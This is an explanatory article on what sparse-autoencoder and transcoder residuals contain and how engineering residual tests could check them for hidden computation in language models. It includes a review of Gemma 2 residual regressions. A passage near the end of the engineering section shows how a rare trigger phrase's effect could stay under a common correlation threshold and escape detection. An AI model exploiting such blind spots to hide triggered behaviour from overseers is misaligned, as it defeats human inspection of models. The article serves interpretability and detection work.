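# The unexplained residual of feature decompositions, and how to test it for hidden model computation

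## What a feature decomposition is and what it leaves out

A feature decomposition approximates the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few simpler parts that a person can hope to understand. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. The most common tool for decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that researchers train to reproduce the network's internal state from a small number of learned components. In practice the copy is never exact, and the difference between the original state and the copy is called the residual. The later parts of the network run on the original state, which includes the residual, so anyone who uses a decomposition to check what a model is doing needs to know what the residual contains.

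### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) summarizes their arithmetic. The model first turns each token and its position into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each with two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This running sum is called the residual stream,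 and it is unrelated to the residual of a decomposition. An activation, written x, is the vector at one layer and one token.

An activation can't be interpreted directly. Looking at single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, did not solve this, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. On this account, a feature is a direction that spans many neurons, and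 researchers try to find these directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did so for a one-layer transformer with an SAE, and much of the field adopted the method.

This premise is now disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that had convinced much of the field of superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, describable and predictable enough to study directly. If they are right, there is less reason to train decompositions. But people rely on the existing ones, and what those leave out would still be an open question.

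### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂, the reconstruction:

z = σ(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, a learned unit that may or may not match a feature of the network. The columns of the matrix D are the latents' directions, and together they form the dictionary. U is the encoder's matrix, b and c are fixed offsets, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in this general form:

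loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. For a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction, so some residual is expected.

Two numbers describe a trained SAE: its width, the count of latents in the dictionary, and its L0, the average count of latents active on a token. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative entries to zero, and penalised the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). Two later rules for σ recur in the experiments:

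- TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k and no penalty is necessary.
- JumpReLU keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and sets it to zero otherwise.

These dictionaries can be very large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers choose the number of latents, so a dictionary with 16 million latents is no evidence that the model has 16 million features.

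A transcoder has the same two equations, but it takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output. Its error term is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖², where x̂ now stands for the predicted output. An SAE describes the network's activations at one point, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of its computation, so a transcoder's residual is the part of the MLP's output that the sparse approximation misses. A cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, reads one MLP's input and helps predict the outputs of all the MLPs downstream. It is unclear how much a transcoder adds to the neurons it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that in late layers a substantial fraction of the active latents closely matched single neurons.

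### The residual and its size

The residual of an SAE is e = x − x̂. A toy case with three dimensions shows how it arises. Let the activation be x = (3.8, 3.4, 2), whose squared length is 14.44 + 11.56 + 4 = 30. Let the dictionary have four latents with these directions, each of length 1:

| Latent | Direction | Score on x | After TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
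| 3 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.8 | 0 |

The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of its direction with x. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which leaves the residual e = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The residual's squared length is 1, about 3.3% of the activation's squared length of 30.

By most standards this is an excellent reconstruction. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with (0.8, −0.6, 0). The result is 3.04 − 2.04 = 1 for x and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for x̂. The SAE has kept 96.7% of the squared length but lost everything this neuron responds to, so a small residual does not rule out this kind of loss.

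Over a whole dataset the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the residual with the activations' spread around their mean x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than answering x̄ every time.

FVU can be misleadingly low, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) documents in ten language models. Transformers often produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Because of them, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers can lie along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, and FVU weights every direction by its variance, so the FVU is very low however poorly the SAE reconstructs the other directions. If the dominant direction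 has a share w of the variance, the FVU over all the other directions is about FVU / (1 − w). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is roughly 890 times the overall FVU. In the released Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the ratio is only about 2.1. Comparing FVUs between models is therefore of little use without knowing w for each.

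A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents around one high-variance direction. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE also trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two latents for the same direction.

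### What a residual may contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a simple model of where residuals come from. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense component, and that an SAE learns only the most common features, with some error. Then

e = Unlearned(x) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

where the first term is the sum of the features missing from the dictionary, the second is whatever has no sparse description, and the third is the gap between the learned features and the SAE's version of them.

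Part of the residual comes from features the SAE has not learned. A feature that seldom appears in the training data is a likely candidate, however important it is when it does appear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE with 13 million latents on Claude. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes a theory in which larger SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. The theory's predictions held for SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models.

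Other features may have the wrong shape for a dictionary of single directions. Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane, and the dictionary can only approximate such a curve by using many latents, each covering part of it. A dense component is even harder to capture, because it uses many directions at once on most tokens, and a code with a few dozen active latents has too few to represent it.

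Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can select the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths, because it is only a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several SAEs and replaced the encoder with a slower search that used the same number of active latents. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, so the encoder seems to cause only a small part of the error in those SAEs.

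The SAE also adds its own distortion. An L1 penalty grows with the strengths, so training pushes them below their true values even where the direction is right. TopK and JumpReLU reduce this shrinkage, but Engels and colleagues still found the reconstructions of Google's first Gemma Scope SAEs about 10% shorter than the activations. In the toy case, shrinking latent 1 from 5 to 4.5 would change the residual to (1.1, −0.2, 0), with squared length 1.25. One fifth of that comes from distortion and the rest from the missing direction, but nobody could work out that split from the vector alone.

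Finally, some of the residual may be noise. A network's activations are a fixed function of its input, so noise here means variation with no structure that a dictionary could use. Gao and colleagues found that their reconstruction errors fit a curve with a floor, a level below which adding latents would not reduce the error. They suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for the floor but did not determine its cause.

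Researchers often call all of this "dark matter". Olah used the term more narrowly, for features too rare to extract, while Engels and colleagues use it for everything unexplained. Shi and colleagues warn that published dark-matter figures measure different things. Some papers report unexplained variance, while others report the share of influence in a circuit graph that passes through error nodes (residuals treated as unlabelled causes), or the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. These percentages can't be converted into one another. No one can observe the three terms of the equation separately, so Engels and colleagues instead measure the part of e that a linear map of x predicts (linear error) and the rest (nonlinear error).

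### Measuring whether a residual matters

The most direct test is patching, in which we replace an internal value during a run, let the later layers continue, and measure how the output changes. Since x = x̂ + e, replacing x with x̂ removes exactly the residual e.

One way to score the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the patch, P, and after it, Q:

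KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If three candidate tokens go from probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. A second score looks only at the token that really came next. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gave to it, so lower is better. Researchers often convert it to the fraction of loss recovered, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026) defines as

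loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_clean)

with H_clean the cross-entropy of the untouched model, H_SAE its value with x̂ in place of x, and H₀ its value with the activation set to zero.

A high score is easy to get, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but the patched model's loss was that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zero as the baseline, so their scores are not comparable with scores that use zero.

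A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from a vector, such as whether a prompt is harmful. It tests whether the vector contains that information, not what effect the vector has. Fitting separate probes to x, x̂ and e shows which of them the property can be read from. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

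Shi and colleagues describe a chess-playing transformer in which linear probes recovered the board state with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best SAE latents. Some of that gap could come from information left in the residual, and some from how the latents divide up what the SAE captured. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property, since many properties are linearly readable even in untrained networks. Determining whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

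A residual can contain any mix of noise, missing structure, and computation that the network relies on, and FVU does not measure the proportions. Noise should be unpredictable, and removing it should do no more damage than a random change of the same size. Missing structure should be predictable from some other variable or captured by a better dictionary. If the network relies on the residual, removing it should change particular outputs, and putting it back should restore them.

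## How engineers test residuals: a simple fitted system

System identification, a branch of engineering that took shape in the late 1950s, builds models of dynamic systems, such as engines, cranes and heating plants, from records of their inputs and outputs. No fitted model reproduces a real system exactly, so engineers have to decide whether the residual, the part of the output the model leaves unexplained, is noise or a sign that the model lacks something. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) describes the usual checks. They are easiest to follow on a simple system where we know in advance what the residual contains.

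### A model with a missing term

Let the true system be

y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + v(t)

where t counts time steps, u is an input that the engineer controls, y is the measured output and v is noise. The input has mean 0 and variance 1, and its values at different times are independent. Engineers call a signal white if its values at different times are uncorrelated, so this input is white. The noise is white too, with variance 0.1, and is independent of the input.

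An engineer who doesn't know the equation records 400 steps and fits a model with one term, ŷ(t) = a·u(t−1), choosing the a that minimises the sum of squared errors. The answer comes out close to 1. The residual is then

e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t) = 0.5u(t−2) + v(t)

and its variance is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. (These are average values, and a real record of 400 steps would scatter around them.) The output's variance is 1.35, so the model leaves 26% of it unexplained. That figure alone doesn't tell the engineer whether anything is wrong. As Zhang, Zhu and Longden (2009), in *A Correlation-Test-Based Validation Procedure for Identified Neural Networks*, point out, the true noise level is usually unknown. A sound model of noisy data can have a large residual, and a poor model of clean data can have a small one.

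The whiteness test checks whether the residual is correlated with its own past. After subtracting the mean from e, the engineer computes the autocorrelation at each lag k:

r_e(k) = Σ e(t)e(t−k) / Σ e(t)²

If the residual is white, these values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. About 95% of them should fall within ±1.96/√N, which is ±0.098 for N = 400. Checking 20 lags one at a time would produce about one false alarm per sound model, so statisticians often pool the first m lags in the Ljung–Box statistic:

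Q = N(N + 2) × Σ r_e(k)² / (N − k), summed over k = 1 to m

For a white residual, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, or fewer if the engineer has also fitted a model of the noise. With m = 20, Q averages about 20 and exceeds 31.4 in 5% of samples. Pooling also detects correlations that are individually too weak to stand out. If all 20 autocorrelations were 0.08, each would lie inside the ±0.098 band, but Q would be about 53.

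The one-term model passes. The residual at time t contains u(t−2), the residual one step earlier contains u(t−3), and these two values of u are independent, so every autocorrelation is zero on average. Yet of the residual's variance of 0.35, 0.25 (71%) is structure the model should have captured.

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, reason that white noise is uncorrelated with any other variable, so a white residual contains nothing that depends on the input. The example contradicts this. A white residual may be entirely predictable from another variable, even though it can't be predicted from its own past.

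The independence test looks for that something else among the inputs. It uses the cross-correlation

r_ue(k) = Σ u(t−k)e(t) / √(Σ u(t)² × Σ e(t)²)

At k = 2 the correlation is 0.5/√0.35, or about 0.85, more than eight times the bound of 0.098. Its square, 0.71, is the share of the residual's variance that the missing input accounts for. At every other lag the correlation is zero on average. According to *What Is Residual Analysis?*, a guide from MathWorks, the company that makes the engineering software MATLAB, a peak at lag k means that the model does not properly describe the part of y(t) that comes from u(t−k). The engineer can therefore use the test to detect the fault and identify which term to add.

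With 0.5u(t−2) in the model, the residual is just v(t), and it passes both tests. Its variance is 0.1, or 7.4% of the output's variance, and adding another function of the input to the model could not reduce it.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite way. If the noise drifted slowly instead of being white, the two-term model would pass the independence test but fail the whiteness test, even though it describes the effect of the input correctly. MathWorks recommends paying less attention to whiteness when an engineer only wants to know how the input affects the output.

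The independence test detects the fault easily in this example because the inputs are unrelated to each other. If neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the one-term fit would give u(t−1) a coefficient of 1.45 instead of the correct value of 1, because u(t−1) would account for most of the missing u(t−2) term. The residual's variance would fall to about 0.15, and its correlation with u(t−2) would fall from 0.85 to 0.25. The test could still detect the fault, but the model would look much better than it is.

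A negative lag compares the residual with later inputs. The system can't respond to an input that hasn't happened yet, so a correlation there suggests that the output is influencing the input. For example, an operator might turn the input down whenever the last output was too high. When noise at time t pushes y(t) too high, the operator lowers u(t+1), so the residual e(t) is negatively correlated with u(t+1) even if the model is perfect. MathWorks explains that, because of such feedback, correlation at negative lags doesn't necessarily indicate a bad model, and recommends focusing on the positive lags.

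### Structure that linear correlation misses

Now let the system have one more term, 0.3u(t−3)², and let the input be Gaussian. The engineer fits the two linear terms and a constant. The residual is

e(t) = 0.3(u(t−3)² − 1) + v(t)

The square of a Gaussian variable with variance 1 has variance 2, so the residual's variance is 0.09 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.28. Nearly two thirds of that variance comes from structure missing from the model, yet the residual passes both tests. It is white because each value depends on a different input. It is also uncorrelated with u(t−3) because inputs of 2 and −2 have the same effect on it, so their contributions to the correlation cancel.

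Engineers can solve this by correlating the residual with the squared input, after subtracting the mean of the square. At lag 3 the correlation is 0.6/√(2 × 0.28), or about 0.80, which is as clear a signal as the one for the missing linear term.

Billings and Voon (1985), in *Correlation Based Model Validity Tests for Nonlinear Models*, derived tests of this kind for omitted linear and nonlinear terms. Billings, Jamaluddin and Chen (1992), in *Properties of neural networks with applications to modelling non-linear dynamical systems*, used a set of five. For an adequate model, all of these averages should be zero, apart from the residual's correlation with itself at lag 0:

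| Quantity at time t | Correlated with |
|---|---|
| e(t) | e(t−k) |
| e(t) | u(t−k) |
| e(t) | u(t−k)² minus its mean |
| e(t)² | u(t−k)² minus its mean |
| e(t) | e(t−1−k) × u(t−1−k), for k ≥ 0 |

Squaring the residual as well as the input helps detect interactions. Suppose the missing term is the product 0.5u(t−1)u(t−2). The residual is white, and it is uncorrelated with both the input and the squared input because the product's sign depends on two independent inputs. But the product tends to be large in magnitude when either input is, so the squared residual has a correlation of about 0.45 with the squared input at lags 1 and 2.

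Sometimes engineers have only a series of outputs and no measured input. For that case, Billings and Tao (1990) showed in *Model Validity Tests for Nonlinear Signal Processing Applications* that the ordinary autocorrelation of the residual detects only some of the possible missing terms, while the autocorrelation of the squared residual detects all of them. In the product example, the squared residual has an autocorrelation of about 0.20 at lag 1. But their result for time series doesn't carry over to systems with inputs. In the u(t−3)² example, the squared residuals are uncorrelated from one step to the next, and only a test that uses the input can find the fault.

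Billings and colleagues tried their five tests on small neural networks trained to imitate other systems. One simulated system depended on u(t−1), u(t−2) and y(t−1), with noise correlated over time. They first trained a network without u(t−2) as an input. The correlation between residual and input and the correlation between their squares both went far outside the 95% band, in a pattern that suggested a missing input at about lag 2. After they added u(t−2) and retrained, the network passed every test except whiteness, which it still failed because of the correlated noise. They cautioned that the theory behind the tests covers a narrower class of systems than neural networks can represent, so the tests may miss some nonlinear terms.

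Later versions use more of the available signals. Billings and Zhu (1993), in *Nonlinear Model Validation Using Correlation Tests*, combined residuals with outputs as well as inputs. Zhang and colleagues added a direct test against delayed outputs and wrote rules for interpreting which tests fail. For example, if the residual is correlated only with its own past, the likely cause is correlated noise.

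Few engineers go beyond squares and products. Schoukens and Ljung give two reasons. A correlation among n quantities has n − 1 lags, so there are soon too many results to inspect, and the amount of data needed for a given precision grows very fast with n. It is often easier to fit a nonlinear model and see whether it does better. They describe a hydraulic crane for lifting logs, for which the best linear model had a fit of 42% on data not used for fitting. Their fit score equals 100 × (1 − √FVU), so this model left about 34% of the variance unexplained. Passing the input through a curve before the linear model raised the fit to 72%, or about 8% unexplained. The curve levelled off at high inputs, plausibly because of how hydraulic pressure turns into force.

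### How much of the residual is noise

The bounds in these tests depend on an estimate of the noise, which usually comes from the residual itself. Douma, Bombois and Van den Hof (2005), in *Validity of the Standard Cross-Correlation Test for Model Structure Validation*, showed that this makes the standard test too lenient. A term missing from the model enlarges the residual, which widens the bound. In the one-term model, the bound on the covariance between input and residual is 1.96 × √(0.35/400) = 0.058. With the true noise variance it would be 0.031. The actual covariance is 0.5, which exceeds both bounds, so the difference doesn't matter here.

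The noise estimate used to set the bounds matters when the missing effect is spread over many lags. Douma and colleagues simulated 256 samples from a system that needs a fourth-order model and fitted a second-order one. The cross-correlation stayed within its bounds at every lag, although the model was badly wrong at some frequencies. When they estimated the noise from a much larger auxiliary model instead, the bounds narrowed and the test detected the error. Testing all the lags jointly did not remove the need for a better noise estimate, because the joint test accepted every model from order 1 to order 10 when the noise was estimated from the residual.

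A more direct way to measure noise is to run the same input twice. The part of the output that depends on the input is the same both times, so the difference between the two records contains only noise. In one case described by Schoukens and Ljung, researchers moved volunteers' wrists in a repeating pattern and modelled the electrical response of the brain. Their model explained 46% of the variance on new data. The repetition let them attribute about 10% to noise, so about 44% was real structure that the model lacked. Schoukens and Ljung still considered the model useful because it showed how the brain's response shifts energy from one range of frequencies to another.

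### Choosing the number of terms

Adding a term can never increase the squared error on the data used for the fit, even if the term is worthless. Engineers therefore use criteria that charge for each term. Three common ones, for a model with p fitted coefficients and an average squared residual s², are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and Akaike's earlier final prediction error (FPE):

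AIC = N ln(s²) + 2p

BIC = N ln(s²) + p ln(N)

FPE = s² × (N + p) / (N − p)

The AIC and BIC formulas assume Gaussian errors and leave out constants that are the same for every model. Lower is better in all three cases, and only differences between models matter. For the original system, with N = 400 and a useless third term u(t−3), the average values are approximately:

| Terms in the model | s² on the fitted data | AIC | BIC | FPE |
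|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(t−1) | 0.34913 | −418.9 | −414.9 | 0.35088 |
| u(t−1), u(t−2) | 0.09950 | −919.0 | −911.1 | 0.10050 |
| u(t−1), u(t−2), u(t−3) | 0.09925 | −918.0 | −906.1 | 0.10075 |

For the two-term model, the AIC calculation is 400 × ln(0.0995) + 4 = −923.0 + 4 = −919.0. The second term improves AIC by 500 points, while the third makes it worse by 1. In about 16% of samples, the third term would by chance fit the noise well enough to give the larger model a better AIC. BIC's penalty per term is ln(400), about 6 points, instead of 2, so using BIC would wrongly add the third term in about 1.4% of samples. The larger penalty also makes BIC more likely to exclude a real term with a weak effect.

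FPE estimates the average squared error on new data. As the last two rows show, the third term lowers the error on the fitted data and raises it on new data.

The effect is slight with one useless term but severe with many. Suppose the engineer fits 200 lagged inputs to the 400 samples. The residual's variance on the fitted data drops to about 0.05, half the true noise variance, because the extra coefficients have fitted the noise in that record. On a new record it is about 0.20. FPE predicts only 0.15 because its formula is an approximation that works best when p is much smaller than N. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (Aguirre, 2019) explains that with as many independent terms as data points, the residual on the fitted data is exactly zero and the model is almost certainly worthless.

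Residual tests give little protection against overfitting. Least squares makes the residual exactly uncorrelated with every term in the model on the fitted data. If the model includes u(t−1) to u(t−200), the independence test returns zero at all of those lags, whether or not the terms belong there. Aguirre warns that models with too many parameters often pass these tests, which are designed to find structure that a model has left out, not terms it doesn't need.

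The standard defence is to validate the model on data not used to fit it. Aguirre mentions a common split of two thirds for fitting and one third for validation. The validation data must also reflect the conditions in which people will use the model. Schoukens and Ljung fitted a model to an oscillator with a nonlinear spring, using one type of input signal, and then tested it on another type with almost the same maximum amplitude and frequency content. The second signal drove the oscillator into states absent from the fitting data, where the model's errors were much larger. A validation set drawn only from the first type of signal would not have revealed these larger errors.

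Many models predict the next output from past ones. If an engineer supplies the measured outputs at each step, even a poor model can look accurate, because it only has to predict one step ahead. Aguirre considers such predictions nearly useless for validation and prefers to feed the model its own earlier predictions, so that its errors build up.

### From a fitted system to an SAE

Each of these checks has a counterpart for an SAE, whose residual is the vector e = x − x̂ at one layer and one token.

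| Check on a fitted system | Counterpart for an SAE | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whiteness: residual against its own past | Correlate the residual with residuals at earlier tokens | The dictionary misses something that persists through the text |
| Independence: residual against past inputs | Correlate the residual with activations at earlier tokens or layers | The dictionary misses information that came from there |
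| Negative lags: residual against later inputs | Correlate the residual with activations at later tokens | The network may be carrying the residual's content forward |
| Nonlinear correlation | Correlate the residual, or its squared length, with squares and products of latent strengths | The dictionary misses curved features or interactions |
| Repeated input, or a much larger model, to estimate noise | Use the residual of a much larger SAE | The smaller SAE's excess error is learnable structure |
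| AIC, BIC and FPE | Compare SAEs of different width and L0, with a charge for complexity | A larger SAE's gain doesn't justify its size |
| Validation on fresh data | Measure the residual on unseen text, including the kinds of text on which people will use the SAE | The dictionary doesn't generalise |
| Running a model on its own predictions | Replace activations with reconstructions at several layers in one run | Errors that are small at each layer build up |

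Interpretability researchers have already run at least one similar test. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict an SAE's residual from the activation, which was essentially an independence test with the activation as the input.

The analogy is weakest in that role, because the model in the worked example predicts y(t) from earlier inputs without access to y(t), while an SAE receives the activation it has to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a valid model's residual is correlated with the output at the same instant, because the output includes the noise. In the two-term model this correlation is √(0.1/1.35), or about 0.27, and it doesn't indicate a fault. They therefore exclude lag 0 from their test of residuals against outputs. Comparing an SAE's residual with its own activation is always a comparison at lag 0, so some correlation is likely even with a perfect dictionary.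 A transcoder is closer to the engineer's model, since its input and its target are different vectors.

"Time" here can also mean either the order of tokens in a text or the order of layers in the network. Token order resembles time because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, but when the network is generating the text, the residual at one token can feed back by influencing which token comes next. Across layers, correlation is almost guaranteed. The residual stream is a running sum, so a direction that the dictionary misses at layer 10 will usually still be present at layer 11, where a similar dictionary will miss it again. A failed whiteness test across layers is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond this carryover. The formulas also average over t as if the statistics were the same at every t, which is false for a transformer whose first token has massive activations.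 Finally, features in text often occur together, like the correlated inputs above, so a latent can stand in for a missing feature and hide part of the gap.

Estimating the noise is also harder. A network's activations are a fixed function of its input, so the repeated-input method would put the noise at zero. A much larger SAE only partly shows how much of the residual a dictionary could capture, because it may miss the same structure as the smaller one. The criteria that count parameters assume independent errors and a model fitted by maximum likelihood, but SAE training adds a sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents, so the choice of width and L0 has to rest mainly on other evidence.

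Test results are harder to read when the residual has many dimensions. *Subspace Identification of Temperature Dynamics* (Haber, 2019) models a heated aluminium bar with seven temperature sensors. Seven residuals give 49 correlations at each lag, few enough for a person to check. An activation with 2,000 dimensions gives four million, and about 200,000 of them would fall outside a 95% band by chance. For models with several outputs, *Model Variation Tests for Multivariable Nonlinear Models Including Neural Networks* (Billings and Zhu, 1994) proposes running a global test first, then local tests to find the fault. An SAE researcher could similarly start with the residual's squared length, or with its component along a few directions that later layers are known to use.

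Engineers usually have too few samples, but a test of an SAE can use so many that even tiny correlations count as significant. With 400 samples, a correlation has to exceed 0.098 to be significant. With 400,000 tokens the threshold is 0.0031, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 0.001% of the variance. (Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.) No dictionary matches a network exactly, so with this much data nearly every test will reject nearly every SAE. Rejection then tells researchers almost nothing, and they need to look at the effect size, meaning how large the correlation is and what share of the residual it accounts for.

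Schoukens and Ljung accept errors in a model's structure if they fall below a level the user sets, even when a test clearly detects them. Landau and colleagues suggest 0.15 as a practical limit for autocorrelations, regardless of the exact sample size. They add that an unusually good result may mean the model could be simpler.

Such a limit suits an engineer who cares about average error, but it could be dangerous for someone looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a trigger phrase appears at one token in 10,000 and shifts the residual along some direction by ten standard deviations. Across all tokens, the correlation between the trigger and the residual in that direction is only about 0.1, which is within Landau and colleagues' limit, and the trigger accounts for about 1% of the variance in that direction. Yet the shift would be obvious to anyone who knew which tokens to examine.

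## Gemma 2: how much of the residual can be predicted from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran regressions of this kind on 329 SAEs in their study of dark matter (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They wanted to know why reconstruction error seems to level off as dictionaries grow. Error from features that a larger dictionary could learn would call for a different remedy than error from noise, so they measured how much of the residual a linear function of the activation could predict.

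They used other groups' SAEs, from Google's Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and from Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily than later ones, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on a random 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so each fitted equation had at least 30 samples per coefficient, and severe overfitting is unlikely. But a random split puts neighbouring tokens from the same passage in both sets, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new passages.

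### Three regressions

The score in each regression is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains.

The simplest target is the residual's squared length, ‖e‖², which a linear probe with weights a predicts as a·x plus a constant. Engels and colleagues report an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, although their layer-by-layer results show lower values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. To check whether the probe was just picking out difficult words, they also tried predicting the squared length from the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. All did much worse than the probe, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

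They explain the result with missing features. Suppose the residual is a sum of features that the dictionary lacks, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, with directions perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the activation. If two such features have directions y₁ and y₂ and strengths 3 and 2, then ‖e‖² is 9 when only the first is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. The probe a = 3y₁ + 2y₂ gives exactly these values. The fit is looser if the strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, R² is 0.82. (The paper prints a correlation of 0.73 for this case, but its own formula gives 0.90, which is the square root of 0.82.)

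The second regression predicts the whole residual vector as Bx plus a constant, where B is a matrix. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and was lower for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the residual, but they averaged R² over the coordinates without weighting them by variance. Shi and colleagues point out that this average may not equal the share of total variance explained. If one coordinate has variance 9 and an R² of 0.9, and another has variance 1 and an R² of 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance.

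Shrinkage alone could have produced a high R². If each reconstruction were simply the activation scaled down by 10%, the residual would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The prediction Bx would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with x. The actual value was about 0.5, so B does more than undo shrinkage.

The third regression compares SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. It multiplies a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant to predict a larger SAE's squared error on the same token. The predictions got worse as the difference in width grew, but were good even when it was large. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

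### Linear error and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the residual in two. The linear error is the predicted part, Bx plus the constant, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Dividing the nonlinear error's variance by the activation's variance gives the nonlinear FVU:

FVU(nonlinear) = average of ‖x − x̂ − (Bx + constant)‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this quantity stayed roughly constant as SAE width increased at a fixed L0. A higher L0 reduced it. At the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined this way, it fell somewhat with width, but there were few SAEs to compare.

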